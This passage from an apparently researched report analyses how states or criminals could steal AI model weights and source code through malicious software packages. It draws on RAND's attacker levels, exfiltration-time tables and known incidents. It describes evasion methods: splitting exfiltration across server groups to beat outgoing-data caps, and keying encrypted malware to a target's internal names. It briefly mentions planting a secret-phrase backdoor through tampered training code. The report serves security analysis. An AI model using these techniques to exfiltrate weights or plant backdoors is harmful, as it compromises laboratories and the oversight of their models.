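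| Outgoing rate | 2 TB of weights | The same model compressed to 0.5 TB | 1 GB of source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days | 2 h 13 min |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 13 min |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 8 seconds |
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | under a second |

If a stolen cloud key can read the weights from anywhere, the attacker can copy them directly from storage to a rented server at high speed, without going through the researcher's slow home internet. The transfer also doesn't have to finish before the index removes the malicious release, because malware can stay on a machine long after that.

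The size of the weights file protects a laboratory most if the laboratory limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. RAND includes such a limit, enforced in hardware, among its defences against ordinary state operations, but its experts argued heatedly about it. Some thought it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

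A cap of 1 Mbit/s on outgoing data still allows about 20,000 English words a second, enough to serve thousands of people reading a model's answers as they appear. However, a large service has many groups of machines, each with its own copy of the weights and its own cap. An attacker who controlled 20 groups could take a different part of the weights from each and finish in nine days instead of 185. Researchers also need to move far more data than customers do.

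### RAND's estimates for different attackers

RAND divides attacks into five levels of "operational capacity", according to the people, money and infrastructure behind them. It asked experts how likely an operation at each level was to succeed with each of 38 methods. Two of these methods cover malicious packages. One is compromising code that an organisation builds into its own, and the other is deliberately compromising the machine-learning supply chain. RAND gives both the same scores.

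| Level | Who or what it describes | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | amateurs | up to 20% |
| OC2 | professionals making opportunistic or low-priority attacks | 20–40% |
| OC3 | crime syndicates and insiders | 60–80% |
| OC4 | a standard operation by a leading state agency, comparable to 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million | over 80% |
| OC5 | a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, comparable to 1,000 specialists working for years with up to $1 billion | over 80% |

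The experts scored attacks on an imagined average technology company with only basic security. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained, but not if it only ran code on a random employee's device with no useful access. The scores are therefore not the odds of stealing a laboratory's weights. They are also rounded summaries of opinion, and RAND says that opinions on supply-chain attacks varied widely.

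A well-defended laboratory should do better than the figures in the table, but a state can try more than once. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If a laboratory's defences cut the chance of success to 20% per operation and a state makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Real attempts would not be fully independent, because a laboratory that caught the first would probably tighten its defences.

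RAND's security levels require progressively stricter control of outside software. To resist criminal syndicates, a laboratory should keep an inventory of its software and hold its suppliers to its own standard of security. To resist ordinary state operations, it should run only approved programs and require SLSA Level 3 for all software. The TanStack attack has since exposed a weakness in the SLSA requirement, because its malicious packages had valid Level 3 attestations. At the highest security level, nearly all software must come from the laboratory itself or an extremely reliable source. RAND judged in 2024 that no organisation could yet reach that level.

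### What laboratories disclose about their dependencies

OpenAI has described its package controls in some detail because it had two incidents to explain. Its response to the `axios` hijack included tighter protection for the credentials in its build pipeline, as well as the cooldown and origin checks that it was still introducing when the TanStack attack came. OpenAI has not published how many machines now have these settings, or whether stricter rules apply to the computers that train its models than to staff laptops.

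Mistral AI has disclosed less about what it installs than about what it publishes. In its account of the May attack, the company confirmed that malware reached a developer's device but did not identify which package, if any, brought it there.

RAND interviewed 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. It says many organisations already use many of the measures in its lower security levels. It does not break this down by company, so an outsider can't tell whether a particular laboratory pins its dependencies or installs them from an approved mirror.

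### Whether a state would choose a mass release

Mass releases attract attention. The October LiteLLM malware, for example, was detected within six minutes. An intelligence service that wants to remain inside a laboratory for months has good reason not to send its tools to thousands of strangers, including professional malware analysts. It could instead try to deceive an employee, which would expose the operation to far fewer people. RAND rates a state's chance of doing this as highly as its chance of using a malicious package.

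The `axios` case shows that at least one state-linked group accepts the publicity that a package attack brings. North Korea's hackers often want money, which they can steal before anyone responds. A state trying to steal model weights would usually need more time.

The public record contains only the attacks that somebody caught. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Their accounts are a good reason not to be reassured by the lack of known cases, but they are not evidence that hidden attacks on AI packages exist, since the public record would look the same with or without such attacks.

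A state could also make a mass release much harder to notice. The malware could check the machine's network name, for example, and do nothing unless it belonged to the chosen laboratory. An analyst who read the code would then learn who the target was. To prevent this, the attacker could encrypt the malware and derive the key from something found only on the target's machines, such as the name of an internal server. DevGating used a simple version of this technique, with a key that depended on a common Python library. If the key depended on a secret internal name instead, analysts could tell that the package contained encrypted data but might never learn what the malware did.

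To do this, the attacker must learn the internal name beforehand, and PyPI may remove the package just for containing unexplained encrypted data. The `torchtriton` malware collected machine names and working directories, the kind of information that would help an attacker prepare.

Speed helps a state, though less than it helps a thief. The first data stolen through Ultralytics 8.3.45 arrived within a minute of the release's upload. If a laboratory's automated job had been among the first to install a malicious release, the attacker could have used the job's credentials to set up another means of access before PyPI acted. The laboratory would then have had to find that access as well as remove the package.

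### Stealing or changing code without taking the weights

A laboratory's source code may be worth stealing by itself, because it contains some of what RAND calls algorithmic insights, the unpublished methods that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, two years of progress would cut the computing power needed to an eighth. A thief would gain less than that, because laboratories publish some of their methods and competitors discover others themselves.

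Code is also easier than weights to reach through a package. The weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that researchers keep code on their own hard drives and discuss methods in documents and messages. Malware on one laptop could therefore find valuable material without getting through the third stage. A cap that delays the theft of a 2 TB model by half a year would delay the theft of a gigabyte of code by just over two hours, and the cap may not apply to the laptop.

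Stolen source code also makes stolen weights easier to use, because it describes the architecture someone must know to run them. To train a model with stolen code, a state would still need suitable data, a great deal of computing power and people who understood the code.

An attacker with permission to change a laboratory's code could alter a training program to damage a model's performance, or to teach the model to behave differently when given a secret phrase. Limits on outgoing data would not stop this, because the attacker wouldn't need to take anything out. RAND left tampering with training data out of its 2024 analysis because it is not a way of stealing weights, so the scores in that analysis do not cover this danger.

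No state attack on an AI laboratory through a package is publicly known. Such an attack would be difficult, because colleagues may review changes to the code and a large training run is hard to influence predictably from outside. But write access to important machine-learning code is a realistic goal for an attacker. Stawinski and Khan gained it at PyTorch in 2023, starting by correcting a typo.
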